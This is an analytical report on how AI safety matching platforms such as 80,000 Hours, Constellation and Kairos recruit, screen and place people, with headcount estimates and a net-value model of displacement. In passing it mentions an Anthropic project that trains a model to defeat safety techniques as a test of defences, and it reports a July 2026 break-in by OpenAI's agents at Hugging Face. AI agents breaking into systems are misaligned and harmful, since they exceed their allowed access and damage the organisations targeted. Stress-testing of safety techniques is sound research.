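# Matching platforms in AI safety: do they change who enters the field?

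## How people enter AI safety, and what it would mean to change who does

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Several organisations run matching platforms, which connect people with roles in the field through job boards, career advising, headhunting and candidate databases. Their staff hope to bring in more people, or people who suit the work better. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because someone who found a job through a platform might well have found the same job without it.

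Technical AI safety researchers study how AI systems behave and how people can keep control of them. Some work on alignment, or getting a system's goals and conduct to match what people intend. Others work on interpretability, which is finding out what goes on inside a model, or on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. Job advertisements give a fair idea of the daily work. Segye Ilbo (2026), a Korean report on AI safety hiring, describes openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models. OpenAI wanted researchers to design experiments that check whether a model follows human intentions. In one Anthropic project, staff train a model to defeat safety techniques and then see how well the existing defences hold. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

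A lot of the work involves no experiments. Policy staff advise governments and draft rules, and campaigners try to win public support. Generalists do operations, management or fieldbuilding (recruiting, training, funding or connecting the people in a field). Their employers are AI companies, government bodies, nonprofits and university research groups, many of them tiny.

### How many people do this

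McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. He searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. Where only part of a non-technical organisation works on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. The largest entries include the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical posts and 25 in governance, and the European AI Office, also with 50. Dozens of others have five people or fewer.

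The field has clearly grown fast, but the rate is uncertain. His count for 2022 was 400, so his totals imply growth of about 40% a year. The curves he fitted to the years since 2010 show much slower growth, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Part of the gap is probably because his table has one staff figure per organisation, not one per year, so the curves seem to include new organisations but miss hiring at existing ones. The 2022 count may also have been too low. It included 100 people in non-technical work, yet organisations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the non-technical posts in the 2025 table. Either those organisations more than doubled their non-technical staff in three years or the earlier count missed people.

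Readers who commented on the figures suggested that some were too low and others too high. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had counted, and pointed out that the list lacked many Chinese groups and the academics who work on safety without calling it that. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed posts should be counted. McAleese agreed that he had actually measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, as a proxy for the size of the field.

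Estimates diverge most for the AI companies. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 at the first three and has no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a broader definition that included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who protect users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, though none would provide a better one. Replacing McAleese's figure with Glass.ai's would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400.

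Nobody seems to have published a dependable count since. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed the available writing on hiring in late April 2026 and listed a reliable headcount for the year as still missing. In October 2026, Segye Ilbo reported a LinkedIn figure showing a 91% rise in demand for AI safety hires over twelve months. But that figure doesn't measure how many people work in the field, and LinkedIn's category includes people who build safeguards into commercial products. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of somewhat over a thousand people in 2025, and more now.

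### The usual route, and the sideways move

Newcomers often first encounter AI safety through a podcast, a video or a student group. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two fairly standard paths from there. A would-be researcher takes classes in machine learning, reads papers and applies for a research fellowship, a fixed-term programme of mentored research. MATS is among the best established of these. On the policy path, a newcomer studies economics or politics, perhaps volunteers on a campaign, and applies for a policy fellowship. On both paths, a short course commonly comes before the fellowship. For *Survey results*, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how applicants should prepare. BlueDot Impact's introductory courses on AI safety came top, followed by five fellowships.

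According to Zurek, fellowships have become the default way for researchers to enter the field, even though many programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice McAleese's headcount for the entire field a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, suggests a similar share, though Zurek advises caution with it. That rate seems unlikely to hold for the 2026 fellows. Eighty per cent of 2,000 is 1,600 people, and unless many of them are already in the field or are doing one fellowship after another, AI safety would have to more than double to employ them. Clay also leaves open what proportion of fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, which can't be worked out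 from a retention rate.

Some evidence comes from people's own accounts. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys from 2020 and 2023 in which Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, asked a few hundred people what had shaped their careers. 80,000 Hours reports that over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important factors. The respondents were already working in the field or likely to, so the surveys missed people who encountered the same projects but didn't go on to do so. The funder was also assessing its own grants. And a person can sincerely call a student group important to her career even if she would have ended up in the same place a year later without it.

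The main alternative to this ladder is for someone who already has a profession to move sideways into AI safety. An accountant or a security engineer already has the skill and has to learn enough about AI safety to use it there. According to 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, several of the surveyed leaders thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship can be enough, except for technical research.

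Zurek is less optimistic, at least about senior people. She finds that organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside the field but usually want programme managers who know it. They want a head of operations with both long experience and commitment to the mission, and the candidates they see mostly have one or the other. Fellowships help little because most select for research ability, and a generalist's best way in is often a personal connection. A few services are aimed at experienced people. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise people in mid-career, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists some recent programmes, including a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. So far none of these reaches as many people as student groups do.

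### Matching platforms and training programmes

A job board is a public list of vacancies. The 80,000 Hours board includes only those its staff consider promising. Career advising is a one-to-one conversation about which path or role would suit a person, sometimes followed by introductions. In headhunting, a recruiter starts with a vacancy and approaches people who may not be looking for a job. In *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, the research centre Constellation advertises a similar job, helping to get "the right talent into AI safety roles". A candidate database holds profiles that people have agreed to let employers browse. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups, has been piloting one called Talent Commons.

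None of these services makes candidates better at the work. An adviser, for example, may tell a candidate about a vacancy or an employer about a candidate. A training programme tries to improve people's abilities, but it also selects whom to train. The more applicants it rejects, the more an employer can infer from its name on a CV about the admissions process rather than the teaching. If a former fellow gets a good job, the cause might be what she learned, whom she met, or simply that she was admitted. The two kinds of service can also overlap, as at BlueDot, which teaches courses and helps its students find work afterwards.

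### Four outcomes

"Changing who enters" can mean several different things, and a platform may achieve one without the others.

An additional entrant is someone who would not be working in the field without an intervention. Suppose Amina, a security engineer at a bank, has never considered working on AI. An adviser talks her through the options, and a year later she is protecting an AI company's models from theft. She is an additional entrant because she would still be at the bank without that conversation.

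Whether the field has grown by one person is a separate matter. Suppose that Daniel came second for Amina's job and went back to ordinary software work. That is displacement, a helped candidate taking a place that another candidate would have filled. Amina is still an additional entrant, and yet the headcount is exactly what it would have been. The sum is simple enough:

change in headcount = additional entrants − people who would have worked in the field without the platform and now do not

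So if ten people find jobs through a board, three of them would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and two disappointed rivals leave for good, the board can record ten placements while the field grows by one person. Displacement is not always a loss. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for a post is often much stronger than the next, in which case the employer gains from the swap. It adds that some employers struggle to hire anyone, and a person who fills a post that would have stayed empty displaces nobody. Daniel might have found another safety job that nobody else would have taken.

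Allocation is about which jobs people do. Tomas, for example, will go into AI safety regardless of the advice he gets. He has a place on a research fellowship and an offer to run operations at a small institute that has been searching for months, and an adviser persuades him to take the operations job. This is steering, an attempt to influence which field or role a person chooses. Tomas is not an additional entrant, because he would have been in the field either way, but the institute can now pay its staff on time. If his fellowship place goes to someone who would otherwise have given up, that person is an additional entrant. Allocation could matter a good deal because the field trains far more people for research than for other work. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that there would be about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds.

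Composition is the mix of backgrounds, skills, demographics and views among those who enter. For example, a policy institute whose analysts have always been recent graduates of the same few universities might fill a vacancy with a labour inspector in her fifties, whom a recruiter found in a candidate database. The headcount and the job stay the same, but she brings different experience and perhaps different opinions. The mix changes because she displaces another graduate, so people running a platform to make the field more varied cannot treat every displaced candidate as a failure.

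A job board might have forty users who each report finding a new job there. If all forty also read the employers' own websites and would have seen the same advertisements within days, then without the board the same people would have the same jobs. The board would have changed neither the allocation of jobs nor the composition of the field. It could truthfully record forty placements, but its only effect would have been to save those people some searching.

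Real placement counts are rarely so empty, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. 80,000 Hours writes that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time roles in AI safety. It assumes that the courses made each person around 10% more likely to join the field, which comes to nearly 100 careers. This estimate does not allow for displacement. If half of those hundred took places that other candidates would have filled, and those candidates then left the field, the field gained fifty people. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also puzzling because McAleese's figure for the whole field is 1,100. It is more likely that BlueDot counts many jobs as AI safety roles that McAleese left out than that nearly the whole field has taken a BlueDot course.

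## How a matching platform directs people

Staff at a matching platform can inform a candidate about an option, such as a vacancy she had not seen, or persuade her to take it. They can also act as gatekeepers by deciding whether an employer hears about her. Most services do more than one of these. People usually notice when somebody is trying to persuade them, but a candidate has no way of knowing that staff chose not to introduce her to an employer.

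80,000 Hours runs a job board, an advising service and a headhunting service, and it has published the most about how it works. Constellation and Kairos have described their matching work mainly in announcements and job adverts, which are a better guide to their plans than to their results.

### Finding people

Most people come to 80,000 Hours through something they have read, watched or heard. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 6.6 million visits to its website in 2024. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. It then cut back because an internal analysis suggested that the advertising wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough. Staff were therefore already choosing whom to attract before anyone applied. The video team, which started work in 2025, also hopes to persuade viewers to change careers.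 Its first long film, about a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI advances very quickly, had 5.1 million views by September 2025.

Constellation relies more on personal contacts to find people. Its workspace in Berkeley hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations. In the job advert *Talent Mobilization Lead* (2026), Constellation asked for someone to find candidates through networks, programmes and referrals, and to "spot high-potential individuals before others do". Able people who know nobody in those networks are harder to find this way.

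Kairos starts earlier, with university groups and SPAR, its research fellowship. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. According to Kairos, many people say recent events prompted their interest, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Those applicants were interested in AI safety before Kairos was involved, though some might not have gone further without a programme to apply to.

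### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours used to work on a wide range of global problems, though it had ranked risks from AI first since 2016. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff thought that it could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on the dangers, and that there was a chance to influence events before laws and norms settled. They called the decision a bet and accepted that people with other expectations about AI would disagree.

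80,000 Hours staff originally wrote about AGI arriving by 2030. They changed this to "within the next decade" because they now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. The change makes this slightly less urgent, but a decade is still short compared with a career, and the organization has kept its strategy.

The decision affected some services more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Job board staff set a higher standard for listing roles unrelated to AI, and 80,000 Hours warned that they might miss vacancies at less established organisations in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Writers largely stopped writing articles on other causes. Headhunters look for candidates for employers in AI safety and governance, and in related work such as biosecurity.

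Someone who wants to work on malaria can therefore still find a job on the board. But most of the new articles and videos she comes across will be about AI, and the headhunters won't be recruiting for a malaria charity. This may affect what she does even if nobody tries to change her mind.

### Choosing which jobs to list

80,000 Hours staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and they take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. If they already know the organisation and the type of role, they normally spend less than a minute on the details. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult an outside expert. The board carried 5,498 vacancies in 2024. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 92 hours, so a listing doesn't mean that somebody has investigated the job.

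Staff also rate the roles, and the ratings affect the order in which users see them. One setting sorts by date and uses the ratings only to order some of the roles published on the same day. Two others use a formula:

score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^k

The exponent k is 1.8 in the "Recent Ranked" setting and 1.1 in "Ranked". When a vacancy's age doubles, its score falls by about 71% under "Recent Ranked" and 53% under "Ranked", so a highly rated job stays near the top for longer under "Ranked". Few people scroll through hundreds of vacancies, so a job that staff rate poorly may get little attention. This is a mild form of steering, and users can avoid most of it by sorting by date. Otherwise, the board mainly provides information. Anyone can read it, and nobody at 80,000 Hours decides who may apply.

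That may change a little as the board becomes more personalized. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had launched a trial version of a user portal, which recommends jobs to each user and tracks their applications. The portal also includes AdvisorBot, a chatbot that gives career advice. Two people using the portal may get different recommendations, and neither can easily tell what the other was shown.

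### What a listing means

When 80,000 Hours lists a role, it endorses the role but not the organisation. Staff at 80,000 Hours may dislike the employer's mission or think little of its other vacancies. They ask users to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral, because they miss a lot of roles. They may not have heard of a new organisation, they can't read every vacancy at a large one, and they are less able to vet jobs outside the US and UK. They also say there is a good chance that a user's best option isn't on the board. This advice is hard to follow, because someone who searches only the board can't consider a job she has never seen. Leaving a role off therefore makes her less likely to apply for it.

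A positive signal may mean that staff think a job would help to solve a pressing problem, or that it would build "career capital", meaning skills, experience, connections and credentials useful later. A critic from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, complained that users couldn't tell which was meant. In a Twitter poll of 140 people from the movement, 55% said that they hadn't known the board mixed the two kinds of job, and that this mattered. People chose whether to answer, so the share might be quite different among ordinary users. However, those who answered probably knew 80,000 Hours better than most, because it is well known in the movement.

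The worry was that a person might take a job believing the work itself to be valuable when staff had listed it for the experience. In some cases they had listed it because the right recruit might improve a harmful organisation from the inside, a reason that the employer's own advert would hardly mention. (Critics have also disputed whether vacancies at OpenAI belong on the board at all.)

Staff replied that they couldn't score the two separately, because every role offers some of each, but they agreed to highlight the organisations they recommended most highly and let users filter for them. They also rewrote their explanation of why they list roles, and planned to link to public discussion of each employer and put a feedback form on the homepage. In September 2023 the critic wrote that changes to the board had mostly resolved the complaint. In August 2026 the critic looked at the board again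 and thought it was misleading, but gave no reasons. By then 80,000 Hours had stopped highlighting the top organisations in each problem area and was highlighting those with promising AI roles. That change may have prompted the second complaint, but this is a guess.

Another board, the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*, labels each role with one or more "routes to impact", such as direct impact or skill-building. Its entry for a headhunting job at 80,000 Hours has both labels, which gives some support to the staff's point that the two are hard to separate. But its entry for a contract engineer at Kairos has only the direct impact label, so the labels sometimes give users the information the critic wanted.

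### Collecting information on candidates

Advising and headhunting require more information about people than running a job board does. Applicants for advising describe their career thinking on a form, and give more detail if 80,000 Hours offers them a call. The headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates, which they consider incomplete. In *Talent Database Lead*, a 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly half the people eventually hired for the jobs it sought candidates for had never been in the database, and closer to two-thirds for its highest-priority searches. Headhunters can also overlook the right people if their records leave out their strengths or interests.

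80,000 Hours wants information that CVs rarely contain, such as how good candidates' past work was and which kinds of job they would consider. Some would come from the candidates and some, with permission, from people or programmes that know their work. 80,000 Hours expects the new staff member to establish where each set of data came from, what permission covers it, and whether the team would be comfortable explaining to candidates how it uses their data.

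The fields a directory records can determine who turns up in a search. High Impact Professionals launched a directory of about 600 candidates that employers can filter by years of experience, number of staff managed, availability, and time spent engaging with effective altruism, among other fields. An employer who filters on engagement with effective altruism will miss a capable accountant who has never heard of the movement. High Impact Professionals leaves the choice between candidates for a particular job to the employer.

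Until recently every organisation kept its own records of candidates. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* (gergo, 2024) named eight separate collections, including those of Successif, BlueDot and the research centre GovAI. A candidate could impress one of these organisations and remain unknown to the other seven.

### Talent Commons

Kairos wants to solve this with Talent Commons, a shared database that will hold information about people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs. Kairos announced the project in 2026, along with $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund two years of its work. It hopes the database will become the usual place to look for recruits. Kairos calls the database "consent-first" and promises that candidates will always be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it, and opt out.

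Staff at partner organisations will search Kairos's platform for candidates. In *Contract Software Engineer*, a draft job advert from June 2026, Kairos planned a dashboard for candidates and a separate search page for organisations, with agreements about authorised users, limits on who can see what, and a log. It named MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as examples of intended partners, though not all of them may have joined. Kairos hasn't said when it will ask for consent or whether candidates will be able to see who has looked them up.

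The pilot involves several fieldbuilding organisations in the US, and Kairos expects to add many more soon. Kairos wanted the engineer to start by the end of July 2026 and stay for three to five months, so the full system was probably unfinished in early October. Kairos gives no figures for profiles or hires.

The right to opt out is valuable as long as employers have plenty of other ways to find people. If Talent Commons succeeds as Kairos hopes, most employers will look for candidates there, so a candidate who opts out will be harder for them to find. But if she stays, one programme's mistaken view of her could reach all of those employers.

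### Screening and ranking

Most people who ask 80,000 Hours for advice don't get a call. It received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications, compared with nearly one for every three in 2020. In *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours says it looks for people who could excel in a challenging career, make social impact one of their main goals, take an analytical approach, already know its basic ideas, and want to work on the problems it considers pressing, AI above all. Advisers are selecting for outlook as well as ability, so the people they help will have different views from applicants as a whole, even if no adviser changes anyone's mind.

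An AI system does the first review. Staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had assessed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When they are highly confident that the system's decision matches their own judgement, it may take effect without further human review, though an applicant can request one. 80,000 Hours also tells applicants that it reads every application individually, which seems inconsistent with this unless review by software counts as reading. Staff check from time to time that they and the system still agree. These checks should reveal whether the system has drifted from their judgement, but they can't reveal mistakes in that judgement, which a faithful system would copy.

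*Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, another 2026 advert from 80,000 Hours, sets out the steps of a headhunting search:

1. The headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's comments on an earlier list.
2. She uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and adjust a rubric for judging how well candidates fit the role.
3. The system searches the database, and she looks through the top 100 to 300 results.
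4. She removes the weaker ones, adds anyone else she thinks suitable, and sends the list to the hiring manager.

The hiring manager knows most about the job, the headhunter decides what goes in the rubric, and the software applies it to thousands of people neither of them will ever look at. This is a form of gatekeeping, and most of the people it affects don't know it has happened. A candidate in 400th place probably never learns that there was a search. She can still apply if the employer has also advertised the job, but if it hasn't, the ranking has in effect ruled her out.

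80,000 Hours has changed its mind about how much of this work a person should do. In April 2025 it launched an automated version that cut the human time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. In its half-year update, it reported that by the end of that year it was moving effort back to searches run by a person with AI help, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. The 2026 advert again allows 2–5 hours per search. Even so, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, compared with 129 searches in all of 2024. De Santis, who wrote about the vacancies for 80,000 Hours, adds that hiring managers contacted roughly three times as many of the suggested candidates as in a typical quarter.

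Constellation relies more on conversation. Its advert for a talent mobilisation lead describes "vetting and triage" calls, in which staff might help someone work out whether research engineering or a policy fellowship would suit them better. In the same call, staff can tell them about both options, persuade them to take one, and decide which employers to mention them to. A later version, *Talent Mobilization Program Lead* (2026), gives the hire authority to set Constellation's strategy for identifying, assessing and placing people across the field. That is a lot of influence for a small team, as Constellation's website lists just two people under incubation, growth and talent mobilisation combined. The website gives no number of placements.

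### Making introductions

Someone who finds a role on the job board applies like any other candidate. An adviser at 80,000 Hours can introduce the person they advise to an expert or a hiring manager, which may matter more than the advice. An introduction saves her from making a cold approach and gives the employer a reason to read her application carefully. She may also become more likely to apply to that employer simply because of the introduction.

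The headhunters deal less directly with candidates. 80,000 Hours stated in 2025 that its headhunters did not pitch jobs to candidates or help employers assess them. They supply names, and the hiring manager then invites the candidate to apply or to suggest somebody else, and does any persuading.

Constellation does more at this point. Its staff discuss the trade-offs between roles at different organisations, make what it calls "warm introductions", and coordinate the hand-off to the employer. The roles include contract and advisory work as well as full-time jobs. Constellation also supports several research fellowships, and its staff help place the fellows, so many of the people it helps have already got through one competitive selection.

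In *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos argues that 80,000 Hours handles senior headhunting well but that nobody does the same for junior candidates. Kairos plans to match people from SPAR and its student groups to open roles, and to formalize the process so that a good match no longer depends on someone thinking to ask Neav Topaz, one of its directors. GovAI is building something similar for AI policy. In *Talent Program Manager*, it describes a referral pipeline and possible career support that continues after its fellowship.

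### Following up

Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes stay in touch after a call, and they are most eager to speak again with people whose situation has changed. Of the people they have advised, 76% said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. This figure doesn't measure how many changed jobs, and the advisees may well have taken their idea of "higher impact" from 80,000 Hours.

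The job board's staff don't see who gets hired, so they surveyed 91 organisations for the half-year update. They learnt of about 181 new placements that they attribute to the board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about a fifth of top candidates had come from the board. Employers had also received more weak applicants than in 2024, which is a drawback of showing every vacancy to everyone.

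Headhunters get feedback more quickly, and they use it in choosing later candidates. A hiring manager's comments on the first list lead to a new rubric, and 80,000 Hours wants its headhunters to build their reasoning into the system for future searches. It now estimates a one in six chance that the person who eventually gets a job was on the list it sent, but some of those people would have applied anyway. From 2023 to the middle of 2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learnt of 24 placements in which it thought the search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. This is a better measure of how often the searches affect who gets hired, though the number will have risen as more news came in, and the service has changed since.

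80,000 Hours counted 15 of these cases in the first part of 2025 and described them as roles that would probably have gone unfilled without the search. Its evidence is that the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate, who hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that the search led to that person getting the job, but it doesn't show that the job would otherwise have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired the next person on its own list.

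## The case for and against steering people into AI safety

Most people who steer others into AI safety think they can do more good by recruiting than by working on the problem themselves. They call this the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. If you can spend some time either doing AI safety work or persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of her life, persuading the friend is probably better, because the field then gets her career as well as nearly all of yours.

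80,000 Hours makes the same argument with ten people instead of one. A fieldbuilder who helps ten people into good roles deserves only part of the credit for what they achieve, but those parts could add up to more than she would have achieved alone.

The case for steering people into AI safety depends on three premises: outside influence can change people's careers, the people who respond are able, and the work they go into is good.

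Bergal mostly argues that programmes can deliberately influence people's careers. The people her team surveyed often credited programmes that it funds. She also collected testimonials, including one from Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, who had expected to go into finance. In his second year at university, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more about AI safety instead of waiting until he was sure. The adviser also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to approach. He later came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, so he may well not have entered the field without this help.

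Other people describe a smaller but still useful effect. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient Giving, thinks her friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell would probably have entered the field anyway, but thinks a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Bergal admits she cherry-picked the testimonials, so we can't use them to judge which kind of story is more common.

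Bergal thinks that many people who barely get hired by larger AI safety organisations could found or help lead a fieldbuilding organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, told her that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many could. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. She also has a stake in the answer, since her team gave away more than $150 million for fieldbuilding in 2025. Researchers also do some recruiting without meaning to, because good research is evidence that there is something worth working on.

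The premise that the work is good gets the least attention. In an appendix, Bergal lists ways that fieldbuilders can do harm: they may misrepresent important ideas to the public, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, but she mostly leaves out the opposing arguments and invites anyone who disagrees to talk to her in person.

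One commenter on her post thinks that most current alignment research is useless, as is most work in any field, and that people in AI safety do more good by helping others understand the situation. 80,000 Hours reports the harsher view that the field has done more harm than good by advertising AI's economic potential or by linking safety with liberal politics. If this is right, recruiting more people would add to the harm.

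The value of a recruit also depends on how soon she becomes useful. Another commenter guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved. Kairos now estimates that this takes five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. But the new estimate is for people it considers especially promising, such as the top tenth of SPAR participants, and others may well take longer.

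### Replaceability

In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same people, so the difference she makes is smaller than the 100 lives she saves directly.

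The same is true of a platform that helps someone get a job. A commenter on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gave the example of a research assistant who takes a job that another candidate would have done equally well. Taking the job makes no difference unless the other candidate then does something useful elsewhere.

Todd still thought the argument was sound, but 80,000 Hours came to give it less weight because employers often leave a skilled job empty when a candidate turns it down. More money for AI safety would make displacement rarer still, since an organisation that can afford to hire every good candidate doesn't have to choose between them. When two candidates do compete, the one who loses may take another job in the field, perhaps displacing someone who then does the same. If the chain ends at a post that nobody had been able to fill, the field has lost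 nothing.

How much value a person places on what the losing candidate does next depends on that person's priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* warns that a competitive job may be less valuable than it seems for someone whose priorities differ from those of the other applicants. A person who cares only about AI safety, for example, would see little value in the losing candidate working on malaria.

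### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

net value = A × [v − d × (r − w) − o]

- A is the number of people who take a role because of the platform.
- v is the average value of each one's work.
- d is the share of them who displace someone.
- r is the value that the displaced person would have added in the role.
- w is the value of what the displaced person does instead.
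- o is the value of what the new recruit gave up.

Suppose a platform leads 100 people to take AI safety jobs, each doing work worth 1. Half of them displace another candidate, who would have done work worth 0.8 in the same job and now does work worth 0.2 elsewhere. Each recruit also gave up something worth 0.1. Displacement subtracts an average of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 per recruit, so each adds an average of 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The platform's net value is therefore 60, compared with 100 for the recruits' work alone.

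The formula also covers people who would have worked in AI safety anyway. Tomas counts towards A because an adviser led him to take an operations job instead of a research fellowship. But his o is much higher than 0.1, because the fellowship he gave up was also in AI safety. In principle, o should also account for how easily he could be replaced as a fellow. If someone else takes his place and does nearly as well, the field loses very little research.

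Changing one number at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Net value |
|---|---|
| No change | 60 |
| The platform influences 20 people, not 100 (A = 20) | 12 |
| Each recruit's work is worth less than half as much (v = 0.4) | 0 |
| Nobody displaces anyone (d = 0) | 90 |
| Every recruit displaces someone (d = 1) | 30 |
| The displaced candidate would have been just as good (r = 1) | 50 |
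| The displaced candidate does equally good work elsewhere (w = 0.8) | 90 |
| Recruits give up much more valuable work (o = 0.7) | 0 |

The number of people influenced (A) and the value of their work matter most. An error in A changes the result proportionally, and A is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a recruit would have done without the platform. Economists have at least measured displacement (d) in other labour markets. The value of what people give up (o) gets less attention than displacement but can matter more. Raising o by 0.1 lowers the result by 10, while raising d by 0.1 lowers it by only 6.

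Displacement alone can't make the total negative in this example if each recruit is better than the person she displaces by more than the 0.1 she gave up. But if every recruit displaces somebody equally good, who then does nothing useful, the net value is −10, because a hundred people have left worthwhile jobs and AI safety has gained nothing.

### When a few people do most of the good

The example treats everyone as average. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is often "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best people achieve far more than their colleagues. Kairos assumes the same, which is why it focuses so much on its most promising participants.

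Suppose that ten of the 100 recruits do work worth 5.5 each and the other ninety do work worth 0.5 each, so the average is still 1. Suppose also that each displaced candidate would have been 80% as productive as the recruit in the same job, and is 20% as productive as the recruit elsewhere. If everything else stays the same, the total is still 60, but the ten best recruits account for 37.5 of it and the other ninety for 22.5.

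If those ten would have entered the field anyway, the platform's net value falls to 22.5. The number of additional entrants drops by a tenth, but the net value drops by more than 60%. This could easily happen, because very able people with a strong interest in AI safety are probably the most likely to enter the field without the platform's help. A platform could therefore estimate fairly accurately how many people it influenced and still be badly wrong about how much good it did.

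Heavy tails can also work in a platform's favour. If the ten best recruits displaced candidates who would have been half as good as them, rather than 80% as good, the total rises from 60 to about 68. The organisation 80,000 Hours believes that large gaps between the best and second-best candidates are common in AI safety. But exceptional people tend to have other exceptional options. If each of the ten would otherwise have done something worth 3, their combined contribution falls from 37.5 to 8.5.

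This makes it risky to judge a platform by its number of placements. A service that helps one outstanding person enter AI safety instead of joining a bank may do more good than one that speeds up fifty people who would have entered the field anyway. But its staff would need to know that she would have joined the bank without their help.

### Testing the BlueDot illustration

80,000 Hours' figure of nearly 100 careers for BlueDot is an estimate of A. Rounding it to 100 and using the other values from the example gives a net value of 60.

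The figure assumes that the courses made people around 10% more likely to join the field. That is a guess, though 80,000 Hours seems to mean it as a cautious one, and it isn't quite clear whether the 10% is a relative increase or ten percentage points. A relative increase of 10% would raise somebody's chance of joining from 50% to 55%, for example. About 91 of the roughly 1,000 former students now in the field would then be additional entrants, which fits "nearly 100". But if the courses had added ten percentage points to the chances of all 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, 700 of the 1,000 would be additional. It would help if anyone repeating the figure said which kind of increase they mean.

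In a footnote, 80,000 Hours accepts that the true figure is more complicated. Some former students will join the field later, and there will be more students in future. Others will leave the field, and the course facilitators, who aren't on BlueDot's staff, deserve some of the credit. 80,000 Hours still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. The footnote doesn't mention displacement or what the recruits gave up. Displacement probably varies a lot between former students. One who wins a place on a competitive research fellowship is more likely to displace somebody than one who takes an operations job that an employer has struggled to fill.

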